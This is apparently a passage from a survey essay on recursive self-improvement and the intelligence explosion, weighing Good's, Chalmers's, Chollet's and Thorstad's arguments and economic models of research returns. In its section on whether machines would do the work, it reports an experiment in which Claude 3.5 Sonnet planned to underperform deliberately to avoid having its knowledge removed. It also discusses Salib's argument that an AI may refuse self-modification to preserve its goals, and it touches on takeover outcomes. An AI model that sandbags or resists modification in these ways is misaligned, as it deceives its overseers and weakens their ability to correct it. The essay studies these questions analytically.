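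AI laboratories also improve systems that nobody fully understands. Training is much more directed than mutation, because it calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and does this for billions of weights at once. But it does not reveal what any weight is for. Researchers then compare the trained models on tests and keep the better ones.

Self-modifying programs can also judge changes by their results. Some of Schmidhuber's earlier programs undid changes to themselves that did not lead to faster reward over their lifetime. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent coding agent, tests its changes on benchmarks instead of proving that they help.

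Conversely, a program can have good access to its own workings and still need help to improve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around the early 1980s. EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could inspect, change and test, but its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules. Although it could read and edit its rules far more easily than a language model can read and edit its weights, it lacked a reliable way to judge its changes.

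Zhang and colleagues point out that repeated self-revision in current systems often stops helping after a few rounds, and argue that these systems lack a faithful model of themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, puts more weight on how systems check their work. It finds that systems improve most with the most reliable checks, such as formal proof checkers, and least when a model relies on its own assessment.

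One study in the survey had nine language models revise literary translations. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved accuracy of meaning less consistently. The models tended to shift the text towards their own style instead of fixing the draft's problems.

Both explanations may be partly right, since a better self-model could help a system find its errors. But outside checks make revision more reliable without giving a model new information about its own network. A good test of the conjecture would keep the checks fixed, vary only the quality of the self-model, and measure how long improvement continued.

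### Fewer trials and better aim

Self-understanding could still make improvement much faster. Suppose that a fraction p of possible changes help, and that testing each one costs c. Trial and selection then costs c/p on average for each improvement. If studying itself costs the system s per change and raises the success rate to q, the average cost becomes (c + s)/q. The study is worthwhile when

s < c(q/p − 1).

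Suppose that 1 change in 1,000 improves a machine and each test takes an hour. Blind testing then takes an average of 1,000 hours per improvement. If the machine studies itself for four hours before each test, and this raises its success rate to 1 in 20, the average falls to 100 hours. But if each test takes only a minute, blind testing takes about 17 hours per improvement, while testing with the same study takes about 80. Self-understanding therefore helps most when tests are slow, expensive or dangerous, as they can be for a damaged robot.

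Understanding is also valuable when several changes help only in combination. If an improvement needs three particular changes at once and a random search has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If each change helps on its own, selection can find them one after another in about 300 attempts. A system that understood why all three were necessary could make them together.

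The understanding can come from outside the system. Von Neumann described how an engineer can find a single fault in a machine by repeatedly working out which half of the remaining parts contains it. With 1,000 parts this takes about 10 steps, compared with an average of about 500 if the engineer checks the parts one by one. The machine's only contribution to the diagnosis is its behaviour. A language model could likewise study a copy of its own weights as it would study another model's, without any special access to its own states.

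A system may need to know whether it is making progress more than it needs to know about its own weights. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Eryk Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software they needed, but they did not change their approach when it was clearly failing. An agent that knew very little about its weights might still avoid this mistake if it could recognise that its last ten experiments had taught it nothing.

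### When the "self" is a research process

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. If it is a single model, lack of access to its own weights is a serious restriction. But if it is a company's whole research process, it already has that access, because the company stores the weights, the training code and records of earlier experiments, and can copy or change them all. The company has something like von Neumann's tape, spread over many computers and people, even though nobody there understands everything in it.

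Such a process can improve without meeting the conditions of the necessity theorem. It brings in chips, staff and data from outside, so it is not self-contained, and no single part has to redesign the whole. One model could write training code, another could run experiments and a third could examine the results, much as engineers can design an aircraft together without any one of them understanding every part.

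Improving a research process does require some knowledge of that process, such as which methods have worked and which tests have been misleading. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* mentions "scientific amnesia", in which results improve from one research campaign to the next but knowledge about methods doesn't accumulate. Good records could prevent this even if no model could introspect.

People still provide much of the judgement. In nearly all the work the survey covers, a system improves against an automatic check while humans review the outcome. Salvaggio compares a process with no outside signal to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which produces a howl instead of a better sound. The comparison fits a model that repeatedly trains on its own unchecked answers. It fits less well when the process runs programs, checks proofs or carries out physical experiments, because the results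 can contradict its models' predictions.

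## Would a machine better than its designers build a still better one?

A machine better than people at designing machines might start a chain of improvement whether or not it understood itself. Good wrote in 1965 that the chain would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument is only a few lines long and leaves out several steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. (Good's definition)
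2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (stated)
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be far better than any person at designing machines. (follows from 1 and 2)
4. Machine design is a single skill, so a machine that is better at it is also better at designing intelligent machines. (unstated)
5. Being better at this than people is enough to design a machine better than itself. (unstated)
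6. There is room for better machines, now and at each later step. (unstated)
7. The machine and its successors will do the work. (unstated)
8. So each machine will build a better one, in an intelligence explosion. (conclusion)

Step 3 is true by definition, because a machine worse than people at designing machines would not count as ultraintelligent. The definition does not settle whether the later steps are true. Similarly, a super-athlete defined as someone who can outrun everybody might be unable to coach anyone else to run faster.

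Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a reason to accept step 5. An ultraintelligent machine could design something better than the best machine people can design. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design something better than itself. But this assumes the machine has resources similar to its designers'. Good compared the machine with a single person, whereas thousands of people build a modern AI system, relying on decades of earlier research. A machine could be a better designer than any of them and still take a very long time to repeat what they did together. Running many copies of it would shorten that time.

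Building a machine is also much easier than building a better one. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did this after one short request, then tested ways to improve the new model, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, which is unsurprising because Conitzer had only the limited computing power available to an ordinary user.

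Step 4 is doubtful too. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the assumption that all intelligent beings fit on one scale, and predicts that even very capable AI systems will fail at some seemingly obvious tasks. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) accepts Good's conclusion, but not for every machine with humanlike intelligence, because a general household robot might have no talent for AI research. The chain would start only when an AI could understand its own design and do useful work in an AI laboratory.

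### A version that does not mention intelligence

Chalmers, a philosopher, also restated the argument so that it doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Take any ability G that can be compared between systems, such as skill at programming. Write G(x) for how much of this ability system x has, and G′(x) for the most that any system created by x could have. The argument needs two premises:

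G′(people) > G(people)

G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b), whenever G(a) > G(b).

The top line means that people can create a system with more of the ability than they have. The bottom line is the proportionality premise, which must hold for every system in the chain. If one system has 10 percent more of the ability than another, the best system it can create must have at least 10 percent more than the best system the other can create.

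Suppose that people create a system, AI₁, with δ times their own ability, where δ is more than 1. By the proportionality premise, the best system that AI₁ can create is at least δ times as good as the best that people can create. People can create AI₁ itself, so AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, at least δ times as good as AI₁. The same step applies to AI₂ and each later system, so after n generations the ability is at least δⁿ times the human level. If δ is 1.1, it passes 100 times the human level by the 49th generation.

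The proof is valid, so the dispute is about whether any real ability satisfies its premises and whether systems with that ability would use it. Chalmers lists several ways the chain could fail.

| Obstacle | What would happen | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on intelligence | People turn out to be near the highest possible level | It would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the limit |
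| Failure to take off | People cannot build anything more intelligent than themselves | Programs and learning methods can usually be improved once they work |
| Diminishing returns | A 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5% | Perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but small differences between designers can have large effects |
| Weak correlation | Programming ability grows but scientific ability does not | An open question, though better designers could build specialised systems |
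| Circumstances | War or a shortage of energy stops the work | Possible, but there is probably enough energy for many generations |
| Motivation | People prevent the work, or the machine does not want a successor | The most likely obstacle |

Whether machines would keep building better ones depends on how people create the first. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot easily improve the method to produce a genius. Copying a brain in ever finer detail would not make the copy cleverer than the original either. Chalmers expects machine learning to be different, because researchers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer.

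His case against diminishing returns is weaker. If the gains kept halving as in the table, the chain would end only about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers replies that the difference between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped design the computer and an average person would have designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. The example shows that a talented designer can matter enormously, but not that each gain in talent produces an equal gain in the next designer.

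### Do improvements become harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but research on chips became 18 times less productive.

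Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with AI would not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than the people working on it. An AI might remember more and learn faster, but it would also make the easy discoveries first and be left with the harder ones.

The chip example can support either side. Progress continued for more than 40 years because companies spent enough extra money and labour to offset the falling productivity. People supplied that extra effort, but a chain of AI systems might supply its own, with each generation doing more research than the last. Harder discoveries would then slow the chain only if the difficulty rose faster than the research effort.

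Thorstad's next objection is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If one tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. New chips, for example, require mines, factories and power stations. Loosemore replies that clever researchers may find ways around some of the delays. Instead of waiting for a full-sized silicon crystal to grow, an AI might learn what it needs from a much smaller experiment. It is hard to know in advance which delays can be avoided this way.

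A bottleneck slows the machines' improvement but doesn't necessarily limit how good they become. A factory that takes two years to build can still produce a better chip. Loosemore would call even a century of improvement an explosion of sorts, as long as each new machine created a more powerful one. Thorstad disputes the narrower idea that AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. His objections therefore count more against a sudden explosion than against a long chain of improvement.

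Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, citing examples such as Elo, the rating system for chess and Go players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 Elo points of advantage multiplies the expected ratio of game points won to lost by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in that ratio. Chalmers admits that any argument of this kind depends on the scale, since an ability that explodes on one measure may grow slowly on its logarithm. To settle the matter, both sides need to show what the systems could actually do rather than pick a convenient scale.

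### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that a mind cannot become ever more intelligent by improving its brain alone, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up without human company may never learn to speak. People with exceptional brains do not usually solve exceptional problems, so Chollet concluded that the environment limits human achievement more than the brain does.

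He applied the same reasoning to AI design. No individual person can build an AI more intelligent than a human, though civilisation as a whole may eventually do so. In Chollet's view, such an AI would be no more able than an individual person to build something better than itself.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superhuman AI, published a detailed reply, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply accepts that an intelligent system needs experience, but denies that it must need a lot. It points out that people managed to work on the Moon even though the human brain did not evolve in a vacuum. It also argues that if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the delay would hardly prevent an intelligence explosion.

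MIRI's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero. Human masters learned Go from old games and from one another, drawing on knowledge built up over many generations. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and surpassed them all after playing against itself for three days. A single system can therefore outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation, at least in a game.

But Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are complete and never change, and every game ends with a definite result. An AI researcher may not know which question to ask, and may wait weeks for an experiment whose result is hard to interpret. AlphaGo Zero shows that one system can surpass what many people have built up, but it doesn't show that a system could do so in AI research.

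Chollet's examples of people and animals also fit modern AI poorly. A child who grows up in the wild is cut off from human culture, but language models learn from a vast amount of the text it has produced. They start with much of the civilisation that Chollet considers essential, and their successors can start with more.

The computer scientist Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people greatly influence history, but rejected the idea that science advances at a constant pace. Scientists use discoveries to make further discoveries. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes individual intelligence from "techne", a broader problem-solving ability that includes the use of technology.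 In these terms, a chain of machines could improve by building better tools even if no machine was individually more intelligent than the one before it.

Chollet expected AI to help build better AI, but gradually and across a whole civilisation, as earlier technologies have helped to build later ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast this would happen and whether one system could get far ahead of the others.

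### Is there room for improvement?

In 1962, Good considered whether there was a ceiling. He suggested that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might become "mentally unbalanced", much as a company can grow too large to manage. But he thought there were better explanations for why human brains are not larger. A bigger head might make people top-heavy, for example, which would not be a problem for a computer. He considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling.

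Chollet has more recently argued that people are already close to the limit of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into general knowledge, and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell objects that people may be efficient only at the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. A person can write down 500 variables but can think about only a handful of them at once. Towell gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on interactions among many parts.

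Even if Chollet is right about learning efficiency, machines could improve a lot in other ways. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could still run faster, work without rest and share what it had learned with thousands of copies. Those advantages might make it a far better designer.

### Can a program give its successor new information?

Another objection comes from information theory. The algorithmic information in a text or program, written K, is the length of the shortest program that would print it. A short program can calculate a million digits of π, so they contain very little algorithmic information. A million random digits contain far more, because the shortest way to produce them is usually to list them.

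Matt Mahoney, a specialist in data compression, considered a program that writes its own successor without random numbers or any information from outside. Let P₁ be the original program and Pₙ the nth program in the chain. Anyone who has P₁ can recreate Pₙ by running the chain and stopping at the nth program. Therefore

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c,

where K(n) is the information needed to specify the number n, and c is a constant for the instructions to run the chain and stop. Specifying a number of around a million takes roughly 20 bits, so a million generations could add only about that much, plus the constant. It is tempting to conclude that a closed program can hardly improve.

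The formula is correct, but it leaves out the work of calculation. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules and from games against itself. At first, its neural network suggested moves at random. A search procedure used the rules to explore where each move might lead, and usually found a better move than the network had. The program trained the network to suggest the moves the search chose and to predict the winner. The improved network made the next search more effective.

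AlphaZero became stronger than the best human chess players, even though its final network followed almost entirely from a short program, the rules and a supply of random numbers. The rules already determine the best move in every position, but a player has to calculate to find it. AlphaZero did part of that calculation and stored the results in its weights, so it gained a great deal of ability with very little new algorithmic information.

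Calculation alone cannot supply facts that do not follow from the starting information. A program could study the rules of chess forever without discovering how a drug affects the liver. A program that carries out experiments or observes the world is no longer closed, so Mahoney's limit doesn't apply to it. Much of AI research is more like chess than medicine, because how well a new design learns from a fixed set of data is the result of a calculation, even if that calculation costs millions of dollars.

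A model can also fail to pass on information that it has. Suppose that one in a thousand sentences in a model's output mentions a rare disease, and a second model learns only from 1,000 random sentences of that output. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the second model learns nothing about the disease, and neither does any later model that learns only from its predecessor.

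Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this process, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a series of language models, each on text the previous one had written. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round. In 2026 Hector Zenil argued mathematically that as the share of fresh outside data falls towards zero, a model loses variety and its picture of the world drifts.

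AlphaZero also learned from its own output, but the rules of the game determined who won, so the network could not simply rate its own bad moves as good. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* lists model collapse among the failures that occur when a system lacks a sufficiently reliable check. The information objection is therefore a good argument against a model that only rereads its own output, but a poor one against a system that can calculate, run tests and collect new data.

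### Would the machine do the work?

A machine able to build a better one might still choose not to. If a machine refused to design its own replacement, Good's remedy was to let it improve itself instead. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that this may not help.

Salib argues that an AI that builds a more capable successor faces the same danger as people who build an AI more capable than themselves. It may be unable to ensure that the successor shares its goals, and the successor may be powerful enough to get its way. If the AI improves itself, the new version may not keep the old version's goals. An AI that wants to achieve something in the future therefore has a reason not to change its own design.

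This reasoning applies only if the AI has lasting goals, recognises the danger and does not know how to give a successor the same goals. An AI that knew how to pass on its goals could build successors safely, by its own standards. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for an AI that recognises the danger before it learns how to pass on its goals.

Self-awareness could therefore make an AI less likely to build a successor. A program that treats machine design as an ordinary engineering problem has no reason to hesitate. An AI can be reluctant for Salib's reasons only if it recognises that it has goals of its own and that the system it is designing might work against them, which is a form of situational awareness. But a machine that knows its own goals very well might also find it easier to check that its successor shared them.

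A reluctant AI might also do the work badly instead of refusing. In Apollo Research's arithmetic experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned to make mistakes so that developers would not remove its arithmetic knowledge. The experiment did not involve building a successor, but an AI could use the same tactic when asked to build one. A developer who saw only the results might conclude that the AI lacked the skill, so step 7 of Good's argument could fail without anyone noticing.

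People also influence whether a machine designs a successor. Good's paragraph, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces in full, includes the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A docile machine would presumably design a successor when asked, so its owners would decide.

Conitzer models this decision as a game between two parties, such as companies or countries. Each gains 1 point by starting recursive self-improvement, but doing so causes expected damage of r to both. In one version, the damage doubles if both start. In the other, it is the same whether one or both start, because a single disaster would ruin everything.

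| Expected damage | If the other party holds back: start / hold back | If the other party starts: start / hold back |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25, damage adds up | 0.75 / 0 | 0.5 / −0.25 |
| r = 0.75, damage adds up | 0.25 / 0 | −0.5 / −0.75 |
| r = 1.5, damage adds up | −0.5 / 0 | −2 / −1.5 |
| r = 1.5, damage happens only once | −0.5 / 0 | −0.5 / −1.5 |

When r is 0.75, each party does better by starting, whatever the other does. They end up with −0.5 each, although they would have had 0 if both had held back. In the bottom row, neither would start alone, but each would start if it expected the other to. Conitzer compares this to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is already lighting candles, the other might as well enjoy some too.

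The same reasoning could weaken Salib's conclusion. Two AIs might both prefer a world without successors, but each might build one because it expected the other to. Chalmers adds that a single AI that strongly valued building better AI could start the chain, provided it came first and others could not stop it.

### Better in what way?

Good argued that the machines would improve, but his argument does not cover what they would be like. He admitted he could not guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would use to design later ones. Conitzer thinks researchers still have no clear framework for predicting the results, even though the major AI companies now take recursive self-improvement seriously.

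In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to begin. Some suggestions were fairly concrete, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security. Another was to make sure the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes.

Conitzer concluded that the participants had different outcomes in mind. The process could stop after producing slightly better AI. If it continued, it might produce a much stronger version of today's systems that still worked mainly through computers, or an AI that ran factories and robots but reasoned in ways people could follow. Or it might produce an AI that understood the world so differently that people could not give it useful advice, much as a dog cannot help its owner decide whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

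Conitzer does not know how anyone would show that one of these outcomes is more likely than another. Keeping people involved might not help much. In a highly automated process, they might only supply hardware and approve the AI's proposals, and they could keep approving proposals they no longer understood.

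## When do successive improvements speed up, and when do they fade?

If each machine in a chain designs a better one, the improvements could come faster and faster or take longer and longer. A model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 separates the two cases. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given set of chips can do, and let E be research effort, such as the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant that depends on the units,

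growth rate of S = E^λ · S^(−β).

The growth rate is the proportional increase in S per year, so it is constant if S doubles at regular intervals. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate unless effort increases. Thorstad, who objects that researchers find the easiest improvements first, is in effect claiming that β is well above zero.

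With a fixed number of human researchers, any positive β makes progress slow down. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of E gives

growth rate of S = S^λ · S^(−β) = S^(λ−β).

Progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

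Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times more efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
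| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 78 months | 30 years |

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and ten doublings take about seven and a half years.

### Why the formula reaches infinity

When r is 1.2, the lengths of all the doublings in the first example form a shrinking series:

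12 + 12 × 0.87 + 12 × 0.87² + … ≈ 93 months.

The series has infinitely many terms but sums to less than eight years, so the formula predicts infinitely efficient software within that time. The fiftieth doubling would have to take about ten hours and the hundredth about 35 seconds. Something the formula leaves out would slow the process long before then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, and compares the result to the infinities in physics that show where a theory stops applying.

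Ord's main example of what the formula leaves out is the generation time, which is how long it takes to go around the loop once. Each AI must be built and trained before it can help design the next one. Reaching infinity by a fixed date would require infinitely many trips around the loop, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero. If each trip took at least a day, at most 365 could fit into a year, and each would add a finite amount.

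Progress could still be extremely fast. If every trip squared the efficiency, three trips would raise it from 10 to 100,000,000. Ord therefore distinguishes growth that is faster than exponential from growth that reaches infinity, and considers the first much more likely. Growth of 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

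### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated research and development (R&D) could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill examined computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for the research organisation Epoch AI. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three extend below 1, so improvements could still fade in those fields. They concluded that the debate rests on weak data and that experiments would be the best way to improve it.

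*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates what these estimates would mean if AI did all the research. λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01 across the three fields, so each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the last. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

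Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation leaves out delays and shortages of chips and data. Its ninth doubling would take about 16 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers might avoid this delay by improving a trained model instead of training a new one, or by making training faster. The formula would also reach infinity less than two months after the tenfold speed-up, which is another reason to treat the timing with caution.

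The estimate of λ is also suspiciously high. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Chips became much more plentiful over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra computing power. Chan and colleagues expect the growth in chips to make r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock. Some software advances, including the transformer design behind modern language models, help much more when developers have a lot of computing power.

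Other errors could make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements to the later stages of training and to the tools that models use. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more researchers, although even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one. Effort is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

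Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort, which includes chips as well as people, have both roughly tripled each year. They also work out when progress would accelerate while people still do part of the research. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the general measure of AI ability, by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent per point.

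That comparison depends heavily on how fast software has improved. The tripling comes from a 2024 study of only the first stage of training, while a 2026 estimate for the whole process of building a model is tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, the higher figure would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But effort has probably grown faster recently, which would lower r again.

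All these estimates use a single number for software quality, although a new system can be cheaper to run, able to do new things, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these gains. In its model, research consists of many necessary tasks, some of which only people can do. Cheaper AI labour helps with the tasks AI can already do, but the remaining tasks eventually hold up the work unless AI can also do more of them. For example, a billion copies of an AI that could write code but not choose sensible experiments would still have to wait for someone to choose them. Both kinds of gain also have to outpace diminishing returns.

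### What if experiments need more chips?

An AI company that automated its research would have plenty of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million full-time researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for ten times fewer or more. But these AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas, and making the software more efficient would not increase the number of chips.

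How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily researchers can replace one input with another. Suppose that wages rise by 1 percent compared with the price of computing. A company that minimises its costs will then use about σ percent more computing per employee. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs as

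F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

F is effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, L is thinking by people or AI, and γ is the weight on computing. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the part that contains K remains, and extra thinking stops helping. If K and L start out equal and carry equal weight, the largest possible increase in F is 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

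| σ | Largest increase in effective research effort from unlimited thinking |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A bottleneck can rule out endless acceleration and still allow a very large speedup. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the case in which ρ is −0.2 (the third row). Unlimited AI researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times faster, but that would still fit a year of today's progress into less than two weeks.

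Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, the original condition, r > 1, determines whether progress keeps accelerating. If σ is below 1, endless acceleration also requires improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. They consider it fairly implausible that improvements would get easier to find, because even a fixed number of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

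Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee, which suggests that σ is about 2.58. But the models also became much larger, so testing an idea at close to full size required more computing power. When they instead counted how many of these experiments a company could afford, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

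Neither result is secure, because there are only 27 yearly observations. The researchers had no direct record of how much computing went to experiments, so they assumed that it was always one third of the amount used for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Both estimates of σ could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time, especially the one based on the number of experiments, but a constant ratio other than one third would not affect them.

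The disagreement is partly about how more efficient software affects experiments. If it lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, then chips and thinking both become twice as productive, and r > 1 is again the condition for acceleration. But if developers use the gain to build bigger models, and every idea needs testing at the new size, the number of useful experiments stays the same. Researchers can already use small experiments to predict some features of large models, and better predictions could reduce the need for full-size tests. More capable AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips, although building factories and data centres takes years.

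### A reproduction number for improvements

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much more capable an AI would become by investing its mental work in improving itself. He called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment and introduced it with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, one neutron can split an atom and release others. The average number of neutrons that result from one neutron is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

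Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which k is the average number of further reactions that each reaction triggers, and described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more work. If the return on w units of work is log₁₀(w), for example, an AI that puts in 1,000 units gets 3 back, and reinvesting those 3 raises its return only to about 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AI gradually speeds up economic growth. In an "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1, and an AI quickly rewrites its software or gains access to many more computers. Yudkowsky warned against taking the comparison too far, because an AI might work around an obstacle, whereas uranium does not try to get around the rods that slow its reaction.

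Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a more precise version of k. His reproduction number is

R = χa/h.

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, and h is how quickly progress becomes harder. In Jones's model, if AI does all the research and none of the benefit is lost, R equals r. But ideas can fail in testing, wait for human review or never make it into the next model. If r is 1.2 and only 80 percent of the benefit gets through, R is 0.96, and each gain leads to a smaller one.

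Delay affects how quickly the gains build up, but not whether R is above 1. In the Chicago pile, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because a small share of them appeared after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, if R is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, its effect can grow by at most 20 percent every six months, however many researchers work on it.

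Extra staff or chips can therefore speed up progress without making it self-amplifying, so it is hard to tell from speed alone whether R has passed 1. A company could improve its models rapidly just by spending more, while a process with R slightly above 1 might at first look like ordinary progress. Burtsev recommends measuring whether each gain in research ability makes the next one easier to achieve.

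Burtsev also extends the calculation to several laboratories. Suppose there are two, and each unit of improvement at one leads to 0.8 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone, but together each unit leads to 1.2 more. Publishing research or hiring from a competitor could therefore make improvements speed up when they would otherwise fade.

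### Acceleration, time and the final level

Even when R stays below 1, feedback can help AI reach a given level of ability years sooner. Burtsev simulated progress towards a fixed ceiling, placing human-level AI halfway to it and superintelligence 80 percent of the way. He set the timescale so that human-level AI would take 24 years without feedback, then varied only the strength of the feedback.

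| Strength of feedback | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| Weak, with R always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Moderate, with R slightly above 1 for a time | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strong | 8.4 | 11.1 |
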